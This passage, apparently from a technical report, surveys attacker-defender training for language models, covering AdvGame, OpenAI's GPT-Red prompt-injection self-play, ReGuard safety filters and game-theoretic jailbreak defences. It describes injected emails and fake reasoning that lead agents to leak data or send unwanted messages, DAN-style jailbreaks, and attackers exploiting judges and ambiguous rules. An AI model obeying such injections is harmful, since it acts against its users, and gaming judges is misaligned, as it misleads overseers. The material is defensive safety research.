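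The judge's instructions affect what counts as safe. Under them, a plain refusal scores 3 to 5 points out of 10, and an informative deflection that leaks "minor operational details" scores 6 or 7. A defender that maximises this score would sometimes leak such details when it could have refused.

### Learning from comparisons

Paulus and colleagues replace numerical rewards with comparisons because language models judge which of two answers is better more reliably than they assign scores on a fixed scale. To connect comparisons with rewards, they assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

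σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

A reward difference of 1 gives the better answer a 73 per cent chance of winning. With a KL penalty, the best defender for a given prompt has the closed form

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(R_D(y)/β).

For any two answers, the unknown constant of proportionality cancels:

R_D(y₁) − R_D(y₂) = β log[π\*(y₁|x) π₀(y₂|x) / (π₀(y₁|x) π\*(y₂|x))].

The trainer can put the current defender in place of π\* and adjust its weights until the right-hand side predicts the judge's choices. This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, and it needs no numerical reward. The attacker learns in the same way from pairs of prompts. A training step proceeds as follows:

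1. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts.
2. A faithfulness judge discards prompts that have changed the seed's meaning.
3. The defender gives two answers to each remaining prompt, and the judge picks the better one for the seed's category.
4. If both prompts are faithful, the judge compares the winning answer to each and picks the prompt that worked better for the attacker. If only one is faithful, it wins automatically.
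5. Both models update on their winning and losing pairs.

The faithfulness judge is necessary because the main judge sees the seed and the answers but not the attacker's prompt. Hiding the prompt prevents the attacker from using it to manipulate the main judge. But without the faithfulness judge, an attacker could replace a harmless question about cooking with one about gardening. The defender would answer the gardening question properly, and the main judge would mistake that answer for a deflection of the cooking question.

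Moving-average copies of the models in training write the prompts and answers in steps 1 and 3. After each update, a copy's new weights are 95 per cent of its old weights plus 5 per cent of the newly trained model's. The copies change more smoothly than the models in training, and they are also used as the final attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues took the idea from Nash mirror descent, an algorithm with a convergence proof for policies that can be written as a table. The moving average only approximates the mixture of models that the algorithm requires, so the proof does not carry over to AdvGame.

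### A defender's problem that does not involve the attacker

The equilibrium argument assumes that the defender can choose its answers to each prompt without affecting its answers to any other. The defender's objective is then a sum with one term per prompt, and the attacker only sets the weight of each term. The best answers to a prompt are therefore the same whether the attacker sends it often or rarely. The KL penalty makes each term strictly concave, so the best distribution of answers to each prompt is also unique. The attacker's problem against this fixed defender is similar and also has a unique solution, so the two solutions together form the only equilibrium.

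Wen and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam's safety theorem fails for random answers to prompts that the attacker never sends. In AdvGame, a side effect of the attacker's KL penalty is that the optimal attacker gives a positive probability to every prompt its reference model could write, so the defender's objective covers all of these prompts.

But this equilibrium has no safety theorem like Self-RedTeam's, because the defender's objective also penalizes departures from its reference model. The defender is safe at equilibrium only where the judge prefers safe answers strongly enough to outweigh the reference model's tendency to answer harmfully. Suppose a jailbreak makes the reference model answer harmfully 999 times in 1,000 and safely once, and the judge prefers the safe answer 62 per cent of the time, a reward difference of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the optimal defender multiplies the odds of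 the safe answer by e⁵, or about 148, and still answers harmfully 87 per cent of the time. If the judge prefers the safe answer 73 per cent of the time, the defender answers harmfully only 4 per cent of the time.

The separation also depends on the defender knowing what the attacker was asked to disguise. In the proof, the best answers vary with the seed and its category, but the real defender sees only the prompt. A question about opening a lock without a key could come from a harmful seed about burglary or a harmless one about a lost key. The defender should deflect if most such prompts have harmful seeds and answer otherwise, so its best choice depends on the attacker. The faithfulness judge reduces this ambiguity, but the same prompt can be faithful to both seeds. With finite sets of prompts and answers, an equilibrium still exists, but the simple argument that there is only one no longer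 works.

### Who moves second

When the prompt does reveal its category, the defender in theory does not need to hedge, because it moves second, reads the full attack and can choose the best response to that attack. The solution is therefore the same whether the attacker is weak, strong or absent.

In the control problem, by contrast, the designer fixes the rule u = −kx before any disturbance arrives, and in operation the controller detects a disturbance only through its effect on the state. In the scalar system x' = x + u + w, a controller that knew it faced a constant push of 1 could hold both x and u at −1/2, with an output energy of 0.5 per second. No rule of the form u = −kx gets that figure down to 1. Each control action also changes the state on which later disturbances act, so the designer cannot treat disturbances one at a time, as the AdvGame proof treats prompts. The H-infinity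 problem needs a disturbance player because the controller must commit to a rule without knowing the disturbance.

The proof lets the model choose its response to each prompt independently. In practice, one set of weights must serve all prompts, which is why the attacker matters in training. Suppose a limited model must refuse a harmful request and a harmless lookalike with the same probability. If mistakes on the two are equally bad, it should always refuse when most training prompts are harmful and never refuse when most are harmless. A real model can tell many such pairs apart, but it learns to do so from examples the attacker supplies. The attacker's role is therefore closer to choosing training data than to choosing a disturbance.

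### Does the game or the recipe do the work?

Paulus and colleagues trained defenders from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides the DPO version, they trained AdvGame-GRPO, which keeps the separate models and swapped rewards but, like Self-RedTeam, uses numerical scores. The table gives their results for Qwen in per cent. The first four rows show attack success rates on sets of ready-made adversarial prompts, and the next two show the share of harmless prompts the model answered. DAN is a set of jailbreaks that typically tell the model to ignore its restrictions, and ArenaHard rates answers to difficult user questions.

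| Test | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame-GRPO | AdvGame with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 14.9 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 22.3 | 8.5 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 |
| XSTest harmless prompts answered | 82.4 | 82.8 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| ArenaHard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 51.5 | 61.3 |

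AdvGame-GRPO is the closest available test of the new game, although it differs from Self-RedTeam in its judge and separate weights as well as its rewards. It was much safer than Self-RedTeam on two of the four collections and slightly safer on the other two. It was less safe on HarmBench's undisguised requests, where attacks succeeded 8.4 per cent of the time, against 3.8 per cent for Self-RedTeam. The change from scores to preferences, together with the moving average, then produced a large further improvement on all four collections.

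Paulus and colleagues also removed or replaced individual components of the DPO version, and several of these ablations support the same conclusion. When they trained the attacker only to produce correctly formatted prompts, not to succeed, the defender became less safe while its general abilities stayed the same. Attack success appears to have risen from 4.7 to 5.1 per cent on HarmBench, an increase small enough to be chance, and from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent on WildJailbreak. Even then, both rates would be far below the original model's 31.6 and 69.6 per cent, so most of the improvement did not require an attacker that learns to succeed.

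Removing the moving average, so that the latest models wrote the training text, did far more damage. Attack success rose to 19.9 per cent on HarmBench and 49.5 per cent on WildJailbreak. Both rates are higher than Self-RedTeam's, even though the rewards were still not opposite and the attacker still learned. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model training on its own latest output may overfit to recent changes, which the average smooths out.

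In AdvGame-GRPO, however, the moving average raised attack success from 14.9 to 33.6 per cent on HarmBench, above the original model's rate, and from 22.3 to 55.6 per cent on WildJailbreak. DPO can learn from text that a slightly different model wrote, whereas GRPO works best on the current model's own answers. One could not predict this reversal from the two players' objectives, which are the same with and without the moving average.

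Scoring answers separately instead of in pairs also hurt the DPO version. Training rewards were higher, but safety and general ability both fell, which Paulus and colleagues interpret as the models exploiting the judge. Using a smaller judge also led to higher training rewards, perhaps because it was easier to exploit.

Later work suggests that preferences are not necessary. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the same Qwen model with a GRPO recipe called AdvGRPO. Its defenders match AdvGame on HarmBench and WildGuardTest and answer more of XSTest's harmless prompts, but AdvGame is safer on WildJailbreak and DAN. Removing any component of AdvGRPO raised average attack success over three training runs and usually made results vary more between runs. Paulus and colleagues had already acknowledged that better tuning might improve GRPO.

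The attacker does matter in that study, where a 14-billion-parameter attacker produced a more robust defender than a 7-billion-parameter attacker did. This fits the view of the attacker as a source of training examples, since a more capable model can write more varied and convincing examples.

### Compliance and general ability

AdvGame's drawbacks for Qwen were moderate. The DPO version answered 94.4 per cent of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, down from 100 per cent. Its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 68.1 to 64.5, but its ArenaHard score rose.

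The Llama defender also became safer, but its compliance on harmless jailbreak-style prompts fell further. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6 to 6.4 per cent, while the share of these harmless prompts it answered fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent, slightly below Self-RedTeam's 72.8. Paulus and colleagues attribute this drop to the weaker Llama attacker, which covered fewer of the harmless prompts that provoke refusals. On XSTest, where individual words make harmless questions look dangerous, compliance rose from 84.4 to 88.0 per cent. The jailbreak format, rather than alarming words, evidently caused the added refusals.

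Llama trained with AdvGame-GRPO complied even less, answering only 45.6 per cent of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, though its WildJailbreak rate fell to 1.5 per cent, well below the DPO version's. Its ArenaHard score fell from 33.6 to 20.7, while the DPO version's rose to 41.0.

Paulus and colleagues also tested the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released after latent adversarial training. It started from Llama-3-8B, a close relative of AdvGame's starting model. On WildJailbreak, 5.8 per cent of attacks on it succeeded and it answered 68.0 per cent of harmless prompts, so training against perturbed activations achieved nearly the same balance between safety and helpfulness on this test as training against a trained attacker. It resisted every DAN prompt, while 42.0 per cent of them succeeded against AdvGame's defender. But it answered only 62.0 per cent of XSTest's harmless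 prompts and scored 15.4 on BBH, against 71.8 for AdvGame.

### Readable and unreadable attacks

These tests use fixed prompts. Paulus and colleagues also ran attacks that adapt to the defender, including PAIR and TAP, which produce readable prompts, and GCG, which usually produces strings that look like nonsense. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen on HarmBench requests, in per cent.

| Attack | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame with DPO |
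|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| AdvGame's own attacker | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |

AdvGame's defender resisted readable attacks far better than Self-RedTeam's did. The attacker trained alongside it was also reasonably strong, since it succeeded slightly more often than PAIR and TAP against both the original model and the trained defender.

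AdvGame's defender loses its advantage over Self-RedTeam's against GCG. It still resisted more of these attacks than the original Qwen model did, so some robustness carried over, but GCG succeeded against it more than twice as often as any of the readable attacks. GCG was also more successful with Llama, where it succeeded 24.4 per cent of the time, compared with 9.1 per cent for PAIR.

This gap follows from the attacker's KL penalty, which discourages the strings that GCG finds. Paulus and colleagues accept the limitation and propose a separate filter for text to which a language model assigns very low probability. The filter would have to reliably catch these strings, including ones that an attacker has optimised to pass it, and AdvGame's training provides no evidence that it would.

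## GPT-Red: attacker-defender self-play at a model developer

The text-based games described so far used small open-weight models. OpenAI trains attackers against the models it sells. It does this mainly to defend against prompt injection, because its agents read web pages, emails and files that strangers can write.

### The attacker for ChatGPT Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and its agent views pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections against this agent. Before committing to an attack, this attacker model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again.

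In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on attacks that still work, and uses records of those attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. It does not expect this cycle to end. OpenAI wrote that nobody is likely to ever solve prompt injection completely, and that deterministic guarantees are difficult to give. It aims to find attacks before outsiders do and to make them harder to find. The internal attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it sees the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not disclose to users.

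### One round of GPT-Red's training

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends the method to many kinds of agent and trains defenders at the same time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, name Self-RedTeam among the most similar earlier methods and cite no control theory. They started the attacker from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Each round proceeds as follows:

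1. Draw an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one defender model.
2. Choose where the attacker may write, typically in the output of one tool call, and give it a goal, such as making the agent post a secret key to an outside address.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and submit one final attack. Discard the test runs.
4. Check that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns 0.
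5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from that point.
6. Compute a reward for each side.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

In the test runs in step 3, the attacker sees what the defender did with each draft, and sometimes the probability of each token in the defender's output. The attacker can therefore learn whether a change helped even when the draft failed. In an experiment, an attacker with no special training succeeded more often when it revised an attack over successive queries than when it made the same number of independent attempts.

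### Valid attacks and rewards

An attacker that controlled everything the defender reads could win without exposing any realistic weakness. GPT-Red is therefore allowed to change only one tool output or a set of unprivileged files, such as downloaded market reports, and cannot edit the user's instruction file. Programs and judge models reject attacks that break these rules or don't match the tool's output format.

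For injections hidden in tool outputs or files, the attacker earns its reward if a valid attack achieves the harmful goal. The defender is supposed to ignore the injection and finish the user's task. These rewards are not opposites, since an agent that stops work at the first suspicious sentence defeats the attack but fails the user's task. As in AdvGame, the attacker gets no reward for text that merely disrupts the agent's work.

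Other environments are closer to a zero-sum game. In a direct prompt injection, a user tries to override the developer's instructions, such as an order never to reveal a PIN. A program checks whether the attack succeeded, and the rewards are often symmetric. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it.

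Automatic checks can reward the wrong thing. In one environment, the developer's instructions forbade Unicode symbols and pictograms. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous rules in this way.

### Why GPT-Red faces several defenders

When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against a group of defenders with different strengths encourages the attacker to probe each one. In one early run, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, and many of the attacks it found for one defender did not transfer to the others. Game theorists also use populations of opponents to approximate equilibria, but Wallace and colleagues used them to obtain more varied attacks.

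An academic experiment suggests that variety in the training attacks matters. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers compared two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke into 68.75 per cent of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke into 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks chosen for their vulnerability. The most successful of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

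The test is small, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the team's four set-ups. The researchers say this is because both tools kept rewording a few tricks. Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding a new technique. After PIPETTE training, attackers that rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks.

### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

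GPT-5.6, the model OpenAI wanted to protect, did not take part in the self-play. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) says the company finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, which also included ordinary tasks. GPT-Red's weights therefore did not adapt to GPT-5.6, although a later attacker can train against that model. Precursors of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement.

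The case for training the attacker rests partly on a smaller experiment with direct injections. Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust. In *MAGIC*, by contrast, training against the frozen attacker produced the safer defender on most measures. That attacker had already been fine-tuned on attacks, whereas OpenAI's frozen attackers relied on prompting, which may explain part of the difference.

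Later versions of the self-play attacker also almost always outperformed earlier ones against every saved version of the defender. This is evidence of general improvement rather than a cycle in which the attacker forgets old tricks as it learns new ones.

### OpenAI's own measurements

To measure GPT-Red's strength, OpenAI built a copy of the test environments from a public competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red-teamers.

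The paper describes the same comparison and also reports results for GPT-5.5 without special training. That model roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did much better once it could test drafts on the defender. Access to the defender therefore explains part of GPT-Red's lead, and training explains the rest. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

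The next table shows how often attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6, whose most capable model is Sol. The direct-injection figure comes from OpenAI's announcement. The indirect-injection figure comes from an August update to the system card, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The other figures are from Wallace and colleagues.

| Attacks | Success rate |
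|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, against Sol | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, against Sol | 3.77% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed | 0% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a task domain kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1. In one example, a user asked for a programme for a children's sports camp. A search result contained text that looked like the agent's own reasoning, including a reminder to add a bank account for the fees. GPT-5.1 put the account number in the document, while GPT-5.6 identified the injection and did not act on it.

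The last row reports the hardest test of whether training generalises. For part of this test, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by their success against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each kind of task, and the whole domain of agentic coding. Because the test deliberately includes strong attacks, its rates overstate what an average attack would achieve. They also show that the 0.05 per cent figure applies to one kind of attack, not to prompt injection in general.

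OpenAI says that training left normal capabilities unaffected and did not make the model refuse legitimate requests by default.

### A success rate and a gain bound

OpenAI's figure of 0.05 per cent is an average over the attempts GPT-Red made, whereas a gain bound covers every disturbance. A rate that low still means 50 successes in 100,000 attempts, which is enough to disprove a worst-case claim that all of them fail.

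GPT-Red keeps one feature of the control game, a limit on the opponent. The rules restrict where the attacker can write and sometimes how much. Within those limits, the attacker incurs the same penalty for every text, so the results don't measure damage per unit of attack. There is also no certificate to check, so more assurance requires more searching. In its tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work across many harmful requests.

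A measured rate can also become outdated when attackers improve, whereas a gain bound holds as long as the model of the system is valid. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections fail against stronger attacks adapted to them.

OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, has continued to find new threats. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that agents in simulated environments copied a prompt injection into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI observed no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models against such attacks.

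### Later models and outside tests

OpenAI continued to use the method in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. Half of the fixed prompts in the jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

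Tests by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs competitions for attacking AI agents, were less favourable to GPT-5.6. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results, which OpenAI's competitor Anthropic published. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.8 per cent against GPT-5.5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 2.0 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

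These percentages are not directly comparable with OpenAI's because they count a success if any of the 15 attempts works. If attempts succeeded independently, a success rate of 3.77 per cent per attempt would become 44 per cent over 15 attempts. The small difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 is more informative. It suggests that the latest round of training improved resistance to GPT-Red's attacks much more than resistance to Gray Swan's. It does not show that the method as a whole is ineffective, because GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors.

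Anthropic had a commercial interest in publishing this comparison, but OpenAI's later figures for the same model are no better. In a Gray Swan test of 1,810 attacks from competitions in early 2026, attacks had an estimated success rate over 15 attempts of 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent against Astra. The two tests probably used different attacks, which would explain why Sol's rate differs between them. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled, so training may not account for the whole improvement. GPT-5.6 had resisted every replayed attack from the 2025 competition but did much worse on the 2026 attacks, which shows how quickly a fixed test can lose its value.

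### Similar work at other developers

Anthropic also uses attackers that learn. VentureBeat reports that the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 relied on reinforcement-learning campaigns of 200 attempts. These campaigns measure robustness rather than supply training data. But Wallace and colleagues cite the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card as an example of adversarial training by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for resisting attacks.

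Anthropic's figures show that attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker can retry. In a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate on similar ones could still be as high as 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The result would not limit the success rate for other kinds of attack.

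*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's work. Choquette-Choo and Nasr, who co-wrote it, later worked on GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues group it with earlier research that either prompted models to act as attackers or trained attackers on narrow goals in few environments. Neither Google nor Anthropic appears to have published a comparable account of training attackers and defenders together. Google published only relative improvements for Gemini 3, according to VentureBeat, while Anthropic gave attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 at up to 200 attempts.

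## Guardrails for language agents built from reachability theory

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC score a single exchange, so the defender's answer has no effect on the problem it faces next. But in a control problem, a poor action can leave the system in a state where no later action helps. Reachability theory, a branch of control theory, identifies the states from which a system can still avoid failure. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply it to language agents, which are language models that take actions such as steering a car or filling a shopping cart. Their method draws more directly on control theory than any other language-model method covered so far, and they cite Isaacs's work on differential games.

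### Safety as distance from failure

The state s is the true condition of the world, such as a car's position or a customer's bank balance. The agent's action a is a string of tokens, which the environment converts into a physical action such as turning the wheel. The agent sees only a text description of the world, and its internal state z encodes recent observations and actions. The designer specifies a failure set, such as all collisions, and a margin ℓ(s), the distance from that set, which is negative inside it. Failure therefore depends on what happens in the world, not on the agent's wording.

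The safety value function gives the smallest margin that occurs when the agent does everything it can to stay away from failure:

V(z₀) = max over π of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ),

where π is the agent's policy. The agent can remain safe from exactly those states where V is at least 0.

A car is 30 metres from a wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 10 metres per second every second. It needs 20 metres to stop, so V is 10. If it keeps its speed for one second, it will be 10 metres from the wall and unable to stop in time, so V will be −10. A guardrail that checked only the immediate result would allow this, because the car has not yet hit the wall.

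The value function solves a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(z) = max over a of min{ℓ(s₊), E[V(z₊)]}.

The plus sign marks the next time step. For the car, braking for one second gives min{15, 10} = 10 and keeping its speed gives min{10, −10} = −10, so the maximum is 10. The expression after "max over a" is the safety value of an action, written Q(z, a).

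### Correcting an action instead of refusing it

Most guardrails for language models block an unsafe output without replacing it. This can be dangerous, because a driving agent that refuses to steer may still hit an obstacle. Pandya and colleagues instead use a safety filter, a standard device in robotics. A monitor computes the Q of each action the agent proposes. If Q is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest Q, which for the driving agent would be braking.

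ReGuard is a filter built from a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained so that its scores for possible next tokens became values of Q. The filter relies on the sign of Q, and the usual KL penalty would have shifted Q, so the model was instead restricted to tokens to which its original version assigned high probability. ReGuard can protect other agents without access to their weights.

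### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the main experiment, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two obstacles. The controller repeatedly reads a text description and chooses left, right or straight. The table shows results when each system drives the whole way.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter that sees the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, which sees only text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
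| Same small model, trained on a judge's verdict on each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Success rose from 44.4 to 81.9 per cent when the exact-state filter, instead of a language-model judge, evaluated individual actions. The small model could evidently learn to recover, but the judge could not predict which actions would lead to a crash.

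Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to protect three Llama agents of different sizes, and it gave the highest success rate for each. A version of LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail, had the fewest crashes, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action. The agents it protected reached the goal no more often than unprotected ones.

In the shopping task, the agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, and the untrained small model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems with confidence.

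In a third task, ReGuard advised a driver played by another language model. It intervened when the driver's intended action looked unsafe, and the driver's success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a driver who followed only urgent warnings, the rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. The researchers told ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so this task tested its ability to persuade the driver.

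### Only the controller's half of the game

This training has no disturbance player. The equation maximises over the agent's actions, and nobody chooses the obstacles, the prices or the driver's reactions to do the most damage. The driver that follows only urgent advice comes closest to an opponent, because it does the opposite of any calmer advice, but it follows a fixed instruction and does not learn.

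Pandya and colleagues cite Isaacs in a footnote about uncertainty. If one internal state is compatible with several states of the world, a robust filter must ensure safety in all of them, which leads to a minimax problem. Their filter uses a single estimate instead. Its Bellman equation also averages over what happens next, so good outcomes can offset bad ones. Suppose a shipping charge will leave an order either $30 under budget or $10 over, with equal probability. The average is $10 under budget, so the filter would accept the order, even though half of such orders would go over budget.

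If the outcome of each action is predictable, as it is in the driving simulator, a filter using the exact value function V would be guaranteed to keep any agent safe starting from any state where V is positive. ReGuard only approximates V, and Pandya and colleagues state that they offer no formal guarantee. In the driving task, the monitor approved 44 per cent of the actions after which ReGuard's own recovery policy failed to keep the car safe. Statistical methods could bound the failure rate of a finished filter, but the bound would apply to situations like those sampled, not to the worst case.

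The method also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, and a new filter for each definition of failure. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) addresses the second limitation for robot arms by training one filter that takes the safety rule as a written sentence. The filter reduced violations but transferred only partly to rules absent from training, and its value function does not include an opponent either.

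### The user as the other player

Bajcsy and Fisac had already proposed the two-player version in *Human-AI Safety* (2024), and they later supervised the work on ReGuard. In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help with cooking. Telling the child to fetch a bowl is harmless in itself, but the child may then put a metal bowl in the microwave. A chatbot that considered the child's possible next actions would specify a microwave-safe bowl.

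They model the conversation as a zero-sum game between the AI and a "virtual adversary", who chooses the user's most damaging actions. Isaacs's equation takes the place of the Bellman equation:

V(z) = max over a of min over w in W(z) of min{ℓ(z), E[V(z₊)]},

where w is the user's action and W(z) is the set of actions the designer considers possible in state z. The margin ℓ here depends on the AI's internal state. In the braking example, let the opponent control how slippery the road is. If it can reduce the braking from 10 to 8, the car needs 25 metres to stop and V falls from 10 to 5. If it can reduce the braking to 5, V is −10 and the same starting state is unsafe.

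The opponent's actions are therefore bounded but not penalized, as in robust adversarial reinforcement learning. Aircraft designers set such bounds from physical limits on thrust and angle of attack, but language has no comparable limits. If W(z) contains everything a user could type, the AI may have to be extremely cautious. If the set is narrower, an attacker can type something outside it. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest sampling plausible replies from a language model, which can add replies to the set but cannot show that it is complete.

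They state a theorem for filters of this kind. If the monitor accepts the starting state, the system never enters the failure set, whatever the user does within W(z). The filter allows an action only if a fallback policy could still keep the system safe afterwards, so a safe action always remains. The fallback policy need not be optimal, but the monitor must predict correctly whether that policy will work. As with the H-infinity bound, the guarantee does not require a saddle point.

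A certificate is also possible in principle. It would be a function that never exceeds the margin and that some AI action can keep at or above 0 against every allowed user action. Checking it would mean covering every state where the function is at least 0. Junnarkar and colleagues' checker was slow even with four state variables, and ReGuard's driving input is encoded as almost 380,000 numbers (370 vectors of 1,024).

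Even a valid certificate would cover only failures that the AI can recognise, because the theorem defines the failure set by the AI's internal state. If a remark hurts a user and the AI doesn't detect it, the theorem still holds. Bajcsy and Fisac propose learning both players' policies by self-play, citing Pinto and colleagues' work as one way to do it. For the foreseeable future, they expect learned systems to offer only statistical assurances, not certificates that rule out failure while the stated assumptions hold.

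### Jailbreaks over several turns

Attackers already exploit the state of a conversation. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a dialogue benchmark, found that models' safety scores stay stable for three or four turns and then fall sharply. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model such attacks as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The game's state is the conversation so far. In each round the defender, as leader, accepts, rejects or redirects a prompt, and the attacker then writes the next one. The attacker scores 1 and the defender −1 if a jailbreak succeeds, and both score 0 otherwise.

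This structure captures delayed damage. Redirecting a suspicious request avoids an immediate jailbreak, but the attacker can use the reply to build the next prompt. But the payoffs don't reward the defender for being useful. A defender that rejects everything always receives 0, the highest payoff, so constant refusal is optimal.

Han and Zhu consider the equilibrium of the full game intractable and replace it with a local condition. This condition requires the current prompt to fail and the average success rate of nearby prompts to be at most a small number ε. An equilibrium would require every alternative to fail. If one nearby prompt in 100 works, the average is 0.01, but an attacker who finds that prompt still succeeds.

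Han and Zhu's defence, the Purple Agent, searches for jailbreaks itself and blocks new prompts that resemble any it has found. In 200 rounds against DeepSeek-V3, it reduced the average number of successful jailbreaks from 54.4 to 13.3 for a basic search and from 79.0 to 39.4 for one guided by past success. With Llama-3.1-70B and 100 rounds, the average for the guided search fell from 33.8 to 27.2. When plotted, the successful prompts formed dense clusters without the defence and isolated points with it, which Han and Zhu call a "geometric certificate" of equilibrium. The plot contains only prompts that the search found, so it is not a certificate in the control sense.

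### A barrier function for dialogue

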